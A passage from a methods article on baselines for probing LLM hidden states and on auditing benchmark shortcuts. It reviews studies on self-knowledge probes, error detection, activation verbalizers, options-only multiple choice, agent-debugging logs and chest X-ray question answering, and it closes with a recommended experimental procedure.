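| Qwen2.5-72B | 78.2% | 0.753 | 83.1% | 0.763 |
| Always predicting "right" | about 78.3% | 0.5 | about 83.5% | 0.5 |

Xiao and colleagues highlight that Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, while Qwen predicted Llama's success with 78.2% accuracy. But Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would do about as well as either model. These accuracies are therefore poor evidence about self-knowledge, because both models could match a constant guess whether or not Llama has private information.

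AUROC is more informative. Both models predicted Llama's success much better than chance, with Qwen slightly ahead of Llama. Qwen also beat Llama at predicting Qwen's success, by 0.031, but part of that lead may come from Qwen being a better predictor overall. Averaging over both models removes this effect and gives an AUROC of 0.755 for self-prediction and 0.743 for predicting the other model.

An advantage of about 0.01 is hard to distinguish from noise. Xiao and colleagues report one experiment with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B predicting itself, in two tables, with an AUROC of 0.719 in one and 0.730 in the other. For two pairs of smaller models, the same average is also higher for self-prediction, by 0.009 and 0.005. Self-prediction may therefore help slightly, but the benefit would be tiny compared with the 0.25 by which all of these predictors beat chance on average.

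Fine-tuning might have overwritten any information a model originally had about itself, so Xiao and colleagues also compared five models without fine-tuning. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor for all five, which means it predicted the other four models' success better than they did themselves.

Topic and format may not explain everything, because Qwen2.5-72B, unlike sBERT, has learned many facts. It may predict Llama's success partly from whether it could answer the question itself, which would work because the two models tend to have learned the same facts. The experiment therefore counts against *private* self-knowledge, meaning information that only the model itself has. A model's hidden states could still reflect whether it has learned an answer, provided that another model with broad factual knowledge could make much the same judgment. Ashuach and colleagues similarly found that, on full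 test sets, a probe on another model's hidden states often did about as well as one on the model's own.

Shared difficulty probably explains some of this. Given only the question, a predictor that Xiao and colleagues trained on the results of eight models was about two percentage points more accurate than predictors trained on a single model's results. Learning which questions other models get wrong helped it predict the results of the model it was tested on.

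There is also evidence that probes can detect more than question difficulty. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, a probe on Llama 3.2 3B was 21 to 25 percentage points more accurate than the best text-only baseline on two sets of factual questions, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The baselines used only word counts and simple features of the question, so a stronger text-only baseline might close some of the gap. But with the same kinds of baseline, the gaps for Qwen3-1.7B were only about a sixth to a half as large, so weak baselines alone don't easily explain the Llama result. To settle whether a probe relies on difficulty, researchers need comparisons in which difficulty can't help, such as right and wrong answers to the same question, or questions on which models disagree.

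## Testing whether internal states add anything to the text

### Questions on which two models disagree

When Llama answers a question correctly and Gemma gets it wrong, the question's general difficulty can't explain the difference. Ashuach and colleagues used such questions to test whether a model's hidden states contain information about its own success that another model's hidden states lack. Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B answered three sets of factual questions and two sets of math problems. For each model, the researchers trained probes to predict which of its answers would be right. One probe used the model's own hidden states at the end of the question. The others used the hidden states of the other two models, or of a text-embedding model of similar size, for the same question.

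The researchers call the advantage of a model's own hidden states the *premium gap*:

premium gap = AUROC from own hidden states − best AUROC from another model's

The table gives the range of gaps across models and datasets.

| Questions | All test questions | Only questions on which the models disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | −0.012 to 0.021 | 0.015 to 0.034 |
| Math | −0.025 to 0.000 | −0.060 to 0.012 |

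On the full test sets, only Gemma had a clear advantage at predicting its own factual success. But Gemma's hidden states were usually also the best outside predictor of the other two models' success, so they may just represent questions better. On questions where two models disagreed, all nine factual gaps were positive and statistically significant, while math showed no consistent advantage. The math result rests mainly on MATH, a set of competition problems with more than 2,500 disagreements for each pair of models. The other set, GSM1K, has only 142 to 216 per pair, too few to detect a gap of 0.02 reliably.

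The researchers trained every probe on the full training set and used the disagreements only for testing. Exactly one of Llama and Gemma is right on each of these questions, so a probe trained on them alone could have learned to predict Llama's failures by detecting Gemma's successes from Gemma's hidden states. It would have scored well without any information about Llama.

Training on all questions has the opposite problem. Suppose Llama and Gemma are both right or both wrong on 80% of questions, and a probe perfectly predicts from Gemma's hidden states whether Gemma will be right. The same predictions will be correct for Llama on 80% of all questions but wrong on every question where the two models differ. Testing only on those questions therefore penalizes outside probes for using information that normally helps them, which may explain part of the premium gap.

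Ashuach and colleagues respond to a related objection, that disagreements are harder to predict. They point out that this should lower every probe's score by a similar amount, whereas the outside probes' scores fell more. But the penalty would also lower the outside probes' scores more. The results are still evidence of model-specific information, because Gemma's own success can mislead an outside probe only if Gemma's hidden states contain information beyond the question's general difficulty. The size of the gap is harder to interpret.

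Ashuach and colleagues describe the factual gap as about 5%, meaning 5% of the distance between the best outside probe's score and a perfect score. Shares of this size imply that a model's own probe also scored low on the disagreements, at only about 0.50 to 0.57. These figures are averages over layers. The gap was close to zero in the early layers and became reliably positive starting at about layer 10 to 15, which would fit a model that retrieves facts as it processes the question. At the best layer, the factual gaps were 0.030 to 0.081.

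Much of what the probes detect seems to be the model's familiarity with the things a question mentions. The researchers replaced each question with a list of its names and nouns, in the form "This text discusses...", and trained new probes on the model's hidden states for the list. On factual questions, the new probes kept 54% to 75% of the original probes' AUROC margin above chance. On GSM1K, their AUROC fell to chance, presumably because terms like "savings account" and "$50" don't indicate how hard a word problem is.

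### Two answers to the same question

Researchers can also hold difficulty constant by asking one model the same question several times and comparing a right answer with a wrong one. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* includes this test for Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for every token. The questions are logic puzzles, each with a few facts, a few rules and a statement that is true, false or unknown. A probe read the hidden states over the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning. The test covered only answers that had not stated a conclusion within those tokens.

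In a first experiment, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for a baseline that used only the probabilities the model had given to the tokens it wrote. That baseline contained no information about the question. On 1,164 new puzzles, the baseline also included six facts about each question, such as the number of rules and the number of steps in the proof, and it scored 0.681, almost the same as the hidden states (0.683). On these puzzles, adding the question features to the baseline reduced the gain from the hidden states from 0.153 to 0.053 (95% confidence interval −0.006 to 0.109).

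Question features can't distinguish between two answers to the same question. The held-out data included 73 pairs of a right and a wrong answer to the same puzzle, drawn from 43 puzzles. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of these pairs (interval 64% to 83%). The baseline did so in 52%, so the probe must detect something other than difficulty.

That information was also in the text the model had written. A classifier that counted words in the prompt and the same 48 tokens ranked 75% of the pairs correctly, and a language model fine-tuned on the same text ranked 72% correctly. Holding the question constant rules out difficulty as an explanation, but the two answers still contain different words. A text baseline for this design therefore needs to include everything the model has written up to the point where the probe is applied.

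The difference may have to do with how quickly the model reaches an answer. In 78% of the 237 pairs from the whole set, the wrong answer came earlier than the right one. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the rest. This would fit a model that sometimes reaches a wrong conclusion too quickly and shows signs of doing so in its first few words. The timing analysis was unplanned and came after the main results, so it offers only a possible explanation.

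The effect also hasn't appeared clearly elsewhere. The probe ranked 53% of 253 pairs correctly on grade-school math problems and 57% of 102 pairs on another version of Ouro. Both intervals include 50%, which is chance. Each pair needs a right and a wrong answer to the same problem, and these are hard to collect when a model is usually consistent. Only 130 of the 1,164 puzzles and 93 of the 2,000 math problems had usable answers of both kinds.

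Where the probe stops reading also matters. Earlier versions of the study used all the text before the line marked "FINAL ANSWER", but a later check of 1,557 answers found that 56% had already stated the correct conclusion before that line. A probe that reads this far may be checking an answer already stated in the text rather than predicting one.

### Keeping related rows together

Sampling several answers to each question creates a new risk. Suppose a model gets a question wrong all four times, and a random split puts three of the answers in the training set and one in the test set. A probe can learn to recognize the question and predict "wrong" for the fourth answer. A grouped split prevents this by putting all four answers in the same set.

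*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) shows how large the error can be. Kirin, who also ran the puzzle experiments, uses the same family of models for a different task. A probe reads a model's hidden states for two replies to the same request and must pick the one a person preferred. The first version of the paper reported 84.5% accuracy, which fell to 61.5% with a grouped split and some other fixes.

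In the first version, each pair of replies produced two rows. One was the difference between the hidden states of the preferred and the rejected reply, d, labeled "positive". The other was the reverse, −d, labeled "negative". The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights w, so its scores for the two rows always mirror each other:

w · (−d) = −(w · d)

A probe that learns to give d a positive score automatically gives −d a negative one. With the random split, many test rows had their mirror image in the training set, so the probe got them right without learning anything general about preferences.

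The same kind of leak can push a score below chance. Kirin trained a second probe to label each reply separately as preferred or rejected, and it was right only 21.75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For 74% of the test replies, the other reply in the pair was in the training set. The two replies share the whole conversation before them but have opposite labels, so a probe that relied on features of the conversation tended to give the wrong label. The first version of the paper treated this score as evidence that the model represents preference only as a comparison between replies. With a grouped split, the probe's accuracy is 54.9%, so its score no longer supports that claim.

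A surprisingly bad score, like a surprisingly good one, is therefore a reason to count the questions or pairs that have rows on both sides of the split. The count should be zero.

Comparing replies in pairs has other pitfalls. A more complex network in the first version scored 95.2% because it had learned to favor whichever reply came first, and the test always put the preferred reply first. When Kirin scored every pair in both orders, accuracy was 64.7%. In the second version, the software cut off the end of long conversations, the only part that differs within a pair. This left 8% of the test pairs with identical inputs, and the scoring rule counted all of them as errors.

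The probe's corrected accuracy of 61.5% is clearly better than the 51.8% from always picking the longer reply. But reply length is a weak text baseline. Kirin doesn't compare the probe with a classifier trained on the words of the replies, so we don't know whether the hidden states add anything to the text.

### Adding hidden states to a combined baseline

A direct way to answer that question is to put the text in the baseline and measure the incremental gain from the hidden states. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, did this with an unusually rich baseline. It combined five kinds of information:

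- the prompt
- the option or identifier the model gave as its answer
- the length and format of the answer
- the text of the answer
- signs of confidence, such as the probabilities of the words in the answer and how often repeated answers agreed

A baseline that uses the question, the model's answer and the model's confidence tests whether hidden states would improve an error detector that already uses everything visible from outside the model. It isn't a text-only baseline, so a small gain over it doesn't mean that hidden states would add little to a detector that uses only the question.

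The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on two cybersecurity tasks. In open recall, the model reads a description of a hacking technique or software weakness and gives its identifier from a standard catalog. An answer counts as an error only if it contains an identifier that doesn't exist, so a real identifier for the wrong technique passes. The other task is multiple choice. The table shows the AUROC for detecting errors.

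| Model and task | Combined baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, open recall | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Llama, open recall | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8221 | 0.8292 | 0.8498 | 0.0277 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7689 | 0.7916 | 0.8075 | 0.0387 |

All four gains are statistically distinguishable from zero. On their own, the hidden states detect errors much better in open recall than in multiple choice, but they add far less to the baseline in open recall. For Qwen, the open-recall baseline is so close to perfect that the largest possible gain is 0.011.

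Repeated identifiers probably explain much of that baseline's success. A classifier that saw only the identifiers in Qwen's answers scored 0.983. The same identifiers appear in the training and test sets, so the classifier can learn which ones are made up. Li and colleagues tried to keep each identifier in only one of the two sets but couldn't, because shared prompts and identifiers linked 99.2% of the records into a single group. They then divided the identifiers into five blocks and tested on each block in turn, counting only errors that involved its identifiers. The baseline's AUROC fell to 0.81 and the gain rose to 0.029. The two gains aren't directly comparable because the tests count errors differently, but the gain in the main test may be tiny because the identifiers repeat.

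In multiple choice, the question and options alone are a weak predictor of whether Qwen will be right. A classifier given only that text scored 0.578, compared with 0.829 for a probe on the hidden states. This difference of 0.25 is much larger than the 0.028 in the table. But the probe reads the hidden state at the letter of Qwen's answer, after the answer has been chosen. By then, Qwen's confidence can also be measured without the hidden states. A classifier using only those signs of confidence scored 0.826, which accounts for nearly all of the 0.25 difference.

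Weakening the baseline makes the hidden states look more useful. In the main multiple-choice analysis for Qwen, which included only the text of the chosen option, adding hidden states raised AUROC from 0.820 to 0.849, a gain of 0.029. When the researchers removed the signs of confidence, the baseline's AUROC fell to 0.568 and the gain rose to 0.257, but the AUROC with hidden states fell to 0.825. A paper that reported only the gain would therefore make the second detector look better than the first.

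The way researchers combine the two sources can also hide what the text contributes. Early versions of the puzzle study in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* mixed 24,576 numbers from the hidden states with a handful of simple features and compressed them together. The simple features kept about 0.01% of the weight, so the "combined" probe was in effect a probe on the hidden states alone. Li and colleagues avoided this by training a separate classifier on each kind of information and then another to combine their scores, so the hidden states added just one more score. Their combined baseline for Qwen still scored 0.820 in the main multiple-choice analysis, slightly below the 0.826 from the signs of confidence alone. Compared with that stronger single source, the gain from hidden states falls from 0.029 to 0.023.

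A rich baseline may also need information that isn't available when the probe runs. In the puzzle study, a probe on the first 48 tokens added nothing measurable to a baseline that included how well four finished answers agreed. The probe could still be useful if it let a system stop before generating four complete answers.

### Probes that work on new kinds of question

The strongest case for reading hidden states before the answer comes from probes that still work on other kinds of questions. A shortcut that depends on the topics in a trivia dataset shouldn't help with arithmetic. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested their trivia-trained probes on five other datasets and compared the probes with the text classifier, also trained only on trivia, and with the model's stated percentage confidence. The table shows the AUROC averaged over their six models.

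| Test questions | Text classifier | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (used for training) | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Countries of cities | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Olympic medals | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| GSM8K math problems | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

On the four datasets between trivia and GSM8K in the table, the probe beat both baselines in 22 of 24 comparisons. One exception was arithmetic with Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model, where the model's stated confidence scored 0.913 and the probe scored 0.835. Some margins are smaller than the paper's text suggests. On birth years, the text gives an advantage of 10 to 22 points over the best baseline, but the paper's results show 6 to 12.

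The probes also worked well with only 160 training examples, and with 2,560 they matched the results from the full training set. When a model replied "I don't know", the probe had usually given the question a very low score.

This is good evidence that the probe isn't just recognizing trivia topics. But the probe could still be detecting fame or general difficulty, which would also explain the low scores before "I don't know" replies. The text classifier can't rule this out, because it was never trained on the new kinds of question. On arithmetic, it did worse than guessing.

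A more demanding test would compare a probe on Llama's hidden states with a probe on another model's, such as Gemma's. Researchers could train both to predict Llama's success at trivia, then test them on Llama's answers about cities. If the Gemma probe transferred as well as the Llama probe, the shared signal would be about the questions. If it transferred much worse, that would be stronger evidence of self-knowledge than the current comparison provides.

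Another reason for caution is that probes trained on the smaller datasets mostly pointed in unrelated directions, although those for cities and notable people were more alike. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the probes pick up cues specific to one dataset.

### Describing hidden states in words

Some methods translate hidden states into ordinary language instead of a score. Researchers take the hidden states of a *target* model as it processes a text, insert them into a second language model, the *verbalizer*, and ask the verbalizer a question about them. The verbalizer can be a copy of the target. For example, the target might process a text that mentions the United States, and researchers might ask the verbalizer which currency the country uses. If the verbalizer replies "dollar", the answer may seem to come from the target's hidden states.

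But the verbalizer can already name the currency of the United States, so it only needs to detect from the hidden states that the text mentioned that country. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* by giving the verbalizer the target's input text and the question, but no hidden states. They used six sets of facts from earlier work on these methods, including currencies, foods and athletes' sports. In the main experiment, the target and the verbalizer were copies of the same model.

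They compared this text-only baseline with two methods. LIT trains the verbalizer to answer questions about the hidden states of all the words in the input. Patchscopes needs no such training and uses the hidden state of a single token. The table shows average accuracy over the six sets.

| What the model receives | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, with LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
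| A hidden state, with Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Input text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

On average, using only the input text worked as well as the better method for Llama and outperformed it for Ministral. LIT was more accurate on some sets, such as naming athletes' sports, where it scored 84% for Llama compared with 76% from the text. Its advantage there could come from its extra training in answering questions as well as from information in the hidden states. Overall, doing well on the benchmark doesn't require any information from inside the target model.

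The researchers then tested whether the hidden states contain enough of the input text to explain the verbalizer's success. The test has three steps:

1. Train a separate model to reconstruct a text from its hidden states, using 8.8 million passages from a search dataset.
2. Give this model the target's hidden states for a benchmark item and have it write out its best guess at the original text.
3. Give only the reconstructed text and the question to an ordinary language model, and compare its accuracy with the verbalizer's.

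For Llama, the reconstructed text gave an average accuracy of 0.64, the same as LIT. A verbalizer could therefore reach this accuracy by recovering the input and answering from its own knowledge. The experiment shows that correct answers aren't evidence against LIT working this way, though it doesn't prove that LIT does.

Reconstruction worked less well with the hidden state of a single token. The better of two reconstruction models led to an average accuracy of about 0.31, compared with 0.38 for Patchscopes. The scoring gives Patchscopes an advantage, because it produces one answer for each layer of the verbalizer and is marked correct if any of them is right.

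A better benchmark needs facts that the two models don't share. If the target has learned where a person comes from and the verbalizer hasn't, a correct answer has to come from the target's hidden states. When Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested models with different knowledge, the verbalizers often answered from their own training, even with facts the target hadn't learned. Using two unrelated models would be a more natural way to get this difference in knowledge, but the methods barely work in that setting. When a Ministral verbalizer read Llama's hidden states, LIT's accuracy was between 0% and 20% on the six sets.

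### Choosing among the designs

The right design depends mainly on when the probe reads the hidden states. If it reads them at the end of the question, before the model has written anything, the hidden state is the same for every answer sampled. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question can't test such a probe, because it gives both answers the same score. Researchers can instead use questions that one model gets right and another gets wrong, since each model has its own hidden states for the question.

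A reasonable procedure is:

1. List all the text that exists when the probe reads the hidden states. This is the question if the model hasn't started answering, and the question plus everything written so far if it has.
2. Put all rows from the same question in the same fold, and check that no question appears in two folds. If the labels depend on something else that repeats, such as an identifier, group by that too where possible.
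3. Train the strongest affordable text classifier on the listed text, using the same training items as the probe. If the claim is about new kinds of question, also train a text classifier on those questions, to find out how much their wording gives away.
4. Add the hidden states to this classifier and report four results: the text score, the hidden-state score, the combined score and the gain with its confidence interval. If the interval includes zero, the experiment hasn't shown that the hidden states add anything. If it is also wide, a useful gain remains possible.
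5. If the claim is that the model has information about itself, hold difficulty constant. For a probe that reads the question, use disagreements with at least two other models of similar ability. Train on all questions, and report each probe's AUROC as well as the gap. For a probe that reads the answer in progress, use same-question pairs and give the text classifier the same words.
6. If the aim is a practical error detector, add the answer, the model's confidence and the agreement among samples to the baseline, but only those that would be available when the detector has to decide.
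7. If the method produces descriptions in words, give the verbalizer model the input text without the hidden states. Then test it on facts that only the target model knows.

Before step 5, researchers should estimate how many pairs they need. With about 100 independent pairs, the 95% interval around a score near 50% is roughly ±10 percentage points, and narrowing it to ±5 takes about 400 pairs. Several pairs from one question provide less information than the same number from different questions. In the puzzle study, about one question in nine had a usable pair. At that rate, getting 400 questions with usable pairs would require roughly 3,600 puzzles with four answers each.

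## Interpreting high and low baseline scores

A text-only baseline is evidence about a benchmark, but readers often use it to judge the models that take the benchmark or the quality of its items. Four conclusions are especially tempting:

- The baseline is high, so the full model ignores the intended signal.
- The baseline is high, so the items are flawed.
- The baseline is low, so the benchmark has no shortcuts.
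- The full model beats the baseline, so it has the intended skill.

Each of these is sometimes true, but none follows from the scores alone.

### Equal scores by different routes

Two models can get the same score by solving different items. In AFTraj, a benchmark about debugging AI agents, a model reads the log of a failed run and has to find the first step that went wrong. To do this properly, it has to check each step against the others. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) trained a word-count classifier that saw only one step at a time, so it couldn't make such checks. The classifier found the faulty step in 82 of 163 runs. GPT-4.1, which saw every step up to the current one, also found it in 82 runs.

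The classifier and GPT-4.1 each had 82 successes out of 163, but they shared only 36, slightly fewer than the 41 we would expect if their successes were unrelated (82 × 82 / 163). The tie is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4.1 relies on the same word cues. The classifier found 66% of the errors that researchers had inserted but only 20% of those that agents had made on their own, while GPT-4.1 found 48% and 55%, respectively.

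*Residual accuracy* is the full model's accuracy on the items that the baseline gets wrong. For GPT-4.1 it was 57% (46 of 81), so the model must use something the baseline doesn't. That could still be another shortcut. If a baseline solves nearly everything, too few items remain for the measure to be useful.

A better test is to change the signal and see whether the model's answer changes. Srikanth and Rudinger did this in 2022 with RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. After fine-tuning on SNLI, it scored 70% from the hypothesis alone and 91% with the premise. They then rewrote the premises of 300 pairs that were likely to contain artefacts, so that a different label became correct for each pair. For example, one hypothesis is that a girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise she is walking an ox in a green field, and in the new one she is riding it through the Sahara.

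A model that ignored the premise would give the same answer before and after the edit. RoBERTa gave the new correct label for about 73% of the edited pairs, compared with 16% for a simple model that used short word sequences from both sentences. RoBERTa was therefore using the premise, despite the high hypothesis-only score. Its accuracy was lowest, at 42%, when a neutral pair became an entailment, so artefacts may still have influenced some of its answers.

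### Items that a model can answer by inference

A model can sometimes work out the right answer from the options alone by sound reasoning. *BenchMarker* gives an example in which the options are a soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might rely on a shallow cue and pick the soda can because it is the only drink. But it might instead notice that the other three don't degrade, guess that the question is about recycling, and answer that question correctly.

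Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, looked for the source of options-only scores in four open models of the time. They tested three explanations:

- **Memorization.** They showed the models each question with its options blank, missing or all identical, so only a model that had memorized the item could know the correct letter. The scores almost never beat the majority baseline.
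- **Cues in single options.** They asked the models to judge each option by itself. On two of the three benchmarks, this worked less well than showing all the options together, so the models must have been comparing them.
- **Inferring the question.** They asked the models to guess the question from the options and then answer their own question. They checked 43 cases in which Llama 2 had chosen the correct option and its guessed question made sense. In 42% of them, the guess meant the same as the original.

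Newer models seem to be better at this. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) gave twelve models only the options and examined samples of their written reasoning. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the original 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU if it chose the correct option, but only 9% and 13% of the time if it chose a wrong one.

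These percentages cover only the answers in which a model guessed the question, so they don't measure how much of the options-only score comes from inference. A model's written reasoning also may not reflect how it reached its answer. The reasoning passed some checks, such as mentioning cues planted in the options, but the researchers still treat it as tentative evidence.

Editing the suspected cue gives more direct evidence. One ARC question asks which object could best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine without seeing the question, because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced "car engine" with "gas stove", the model chose the glass bottle as the new odd one out.

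*BenchMarker* applies this distinction by flagging an item only if models can answer it from the options alone but infer a question that doesn't match the original. When GPT-5 judged whether the questions matched, it agreed with human annotators 82% of the time, whereas never flagging an item would have agreed with them 64% of the time.

A model could also produce a matching question from memory. In *From Small to Large* (2026), the strongest of twelve models reconstructed about 25% of hidden medical questions from the answer options, which may mean that the models had memorized some of the benchmark questions. Models that reconstructed more questions also scored higher on the normal test. This could be because they are better at medicine or because they memorized more items. Asking a model to reproduce a hidden wrong option, as Ovcharov did, is a better test of memory, because knowing the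 subject doesn't reveal which wrong answer an examiner invented.

If models can solve an item by inference, whether the item is flawed depends on what its score is used to claim. It may still be a fair test of whether a model knows school science, but it is a poor test of whether the model understands the question it was asked.

### Shortcuts that a low baseline misses

A text-only baseline can't detect a shortcut that involves the image, and adding an image-only baseline doesn't help if the shortcut needs both inputs. Suppose two hospitals, A and B, supply chest X-rays, and each prints its letter in the corner of its images. Staff at hospital A write "Is there fluid?" when there is fluid around the lung and "Can you see fluid?" when there isn't. Staff at hospital B do the opposite.

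| Question | Letter in the corner | Correct answer | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there fluid? | A | Yes | 100 |
| Can you see fluid? | A | No | 100 |
| Is there fluid? | B | No | 100 |
| Can you see fluid? | B | Yes | 100 |

A text-only baseline scores 50%, because half of the answers to each question are "yes". A baseline that sees only the letter also scores 50%. But a model that combines the wording with the letter scores 100% without using any information from the lungs. The wording and the letter each provide 0 bits of information about the answer on their own, but 1 bit together. This information is synergistic, so an analysis like those described earlier would show that the items require both inputs, even though the letter is an artefact.

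*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) built a similar dataset by adding a code word to both sentences of each SNLI pair. For example, A in the premise and B in the hypothesis meant "entailment", while A and F meant "contradiction". Neither code word alone was enough to determine the label.

They also found a milder version of the problem in the real SNLI data. A hypothesis-only model scored 70.1%. Adding just the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, so adding it corrected about 15% of the baseline's errors (4.5/29.9). One such hypothesis is "The young boy is crying", and the last noun of its premise is "camera". Several children in the training data smile at cameras, so the word suggests a contradiction. A single noun is far less than the premise the task is meant to test, though one could argue that this association is knowledge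 about the world.

A baseline can also be low because its model is too weak. On the exam questions that Ovcharov had filtered using Claude Haiku 4.5, that model scored 20.4% from the options, below chance. Of the twelve other models in the first round of tests, ten scored within 1.5 points of what their preferences for certain answer positions would produce. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 32.0% and GPT-5.6 scored the 51.5% reported earlier, but a researcher who ran only those ten would probably have concluded that the options contained no clues to the answers.

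### Extra points from another shortcut

When a full model beats the baseline, the extra points may come from a shortcut that the baseline could not see. Who&When Pro, another debugging benchmark, includes 311 runs of an agent that plays text games. It makes each run fail by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step. As a side effect, the logs of 310 runs show the agent's reasoning up to the faulty step and none after it, so a model that reads the log could find the faulty step by checking where the reasoning stops.

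Xu and Gao fine-tuned two small language models on these logs, and both scored at least 99.7% on runs from other tasks. A baseline that used only the position of each step found 2 of the 311 errors, and a word-count classifier given everything except the reasoning scored 21.2%. Compared with those baselines, the fine-tuned models seem excellent at debugging.

The researchers then filled in the missing reasoning after each error with relevant text, leaving the error unchanged. Accuracy fell by 98 and 99 points in the two trained versions of the smaller model, and by 31 and 36 in those of the larger one. Before fine-tuning, the same text had lowered the larger model's accuracy by only 4.5 points, so the training had taught it to depend on where the reasoning stopped. GPT-4.1 originally scored only 58.8%, much lower than the fine-tuned models, but it lost just 4.2 points, which makes its score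 better evidence of real debugging.

A baseline that always chooses the last step with any reasoning would have exposed the problem, since it is correct in 99.7% of runs. But researchers can only test this rule if they think of it first.

Comparisons with human experts can mislead in the same way. In the audit by Lotfinia and colleagues, three radiologists read 80 chest X-rays and scored 58.8%, 73.8% and 81.3%. The multimodal model LLaVA-Med-7B scored 100%, because it answers "yes" to everything and the finding asked about was present in every X-ray. A text-only model scored 83.8%. On a set of 200 cases where half of the answers were "no", the two radiologists who took part scored 82% and 86%, and no AI system scored above 73%.

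### Swapping the image

The same audit tests whether models use the image by comparing multimodal models, text-only models and a classifier that sees only the X-ray. On 452 questions about findings that are always present, the text-only MedGemma-27B scored 91.8%, though always answering "yes" would score 100%. On 1,976 questions that need the X-ray, its balanced accuracy was 53.0%, close to chance. The best multimodal system, Gemma-4-26B, scored 10.4 points higher on those of the 1,976 questions that both models answered.

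Lotfinia and colleagues then kept each question the same and replaced the X-ray with one from another patient. In the main test, the new X-ray had the opposite label, so if the original showed fluid, the new one did not. A model that uses the image should change its answer, but a model that relies only on the question can't.

Swapping in an X-ray with the same label is less informative. The correct answer doesn't change, so a model that keeps its answer may have read the new image correctly or ignored it.

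A changed answer is not enough either, because a model might react to any unfamiliar image. The researchers therefore also measured whether the answers follow the label. In plain terms, their measure is:

following score = share of "yes" when the new X-ray shows the finding − share of "yes" when it doesn't

A model that always says "yes" scores 100 − 100 = 0, and so does any other model that answers from the question alone. A model that reads every X-ray correctly scores 100.

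Three of the multimodal systems and the image-only classifier passed this test, but they still kept about half of their correct answers when an image with the opposite label replaced the original. LLaVA-Med-7B never changed an answer. The fifth multimodal system, Mistral-Small-4-119B, changed some answers, but the changes did not follow the new image's label. On a second dataset, CheXpert, it changed 8.7% of its correct answers and had a following score of 0.8, compared with 26 to 52 for the four systems that use the image.

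The constructed two-hospital dataset shows why the following score matters. A model that uses only the wording and the letter would change half of its answers after an opposite-label swap, because half of the replacement X-rays come from the other hospital. The real systems that use the image change their answers about as often. But the wording-and-letter model's following score would be 0, because replacements with and without fluid are equally likely to come from hospital A.

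The choice of replacement X-rays matters, however. If researchers took them only from items with the same wording, every opposite-label X-ray would come from the other hospital. The shortcut model would then change every answer and get a perfect following score of 100.

Swapping in real X-rays has the same weakness. Lotfinia and colleagues matched the replacements only on the finding in question, so a system could be responding to something that tends to accompany the finding, such as a tube or the type of X-ray machine. They suggest using edited X-rays that differ only in the finding.

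### Covering part of the image

Researchers can test whether a model uses the right part of an image by covering that part. Lotfinia and colleagues used 452 X-rays on which a radiologist had marked the finding with a box. They put a black rectangle over the box and counted how many of each system's correct answers changed. A black rectangle might change answers just by being unusual, so they also covered an area of the same size elsewhere, usually the mirror-image position on the other side of the chest.

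| Correct answers that changed (%) | Marked region covered | Other region covered |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5 | 15.3 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5 | 13.5 |
| Image-only classifier | 6.3 | 2.8 |

Covering the marked region had more effect than covering its mirror-image position in every case, so the systems get at least some information from the right place. Without this control, Qwen3-VL-32B's 17.5% would look like much stronger evidence than it is. The control may be too strict for findings that affect both lungs, because the mirror-image position can also contain real evidence.

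A system may use the image even if covering the box changes few of its answers. The image-only classifier changed the fewest answers in the table, yet it was the most accurate system on the questions that need the X-ray. It may use evidence outside the box. Of two radiologists who read covered X-rays, one changed 38.4% of their correct answers and the other 13.3%. The boxes are also an imperfect guide. In a sample of 120, one radiologist judged that only 58 covered the main location of the finding, and another judged that only 47 did. For these reasons, Lotfinia and colleagues used only the swaps to decide which systems use the image.

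### Varying the question while the image stays the same

Researchers can also keep the image and change how much the question reveals. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) used 540 images from 21 existing benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four new questions about each image, three with help from the original question and one from the image alone, so that the wording would give away as little as possible. Eleven models answered all the questions, and the table shows results for five of the models.

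| Accuracy (%) | Original question | Rewritten from the original | Written from the image alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.3 | 46.1 | 35.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.3 | 45.7 | 42.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 61.1 | 46.3 | 33.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 50.2 | 20.6 | 15.9 |
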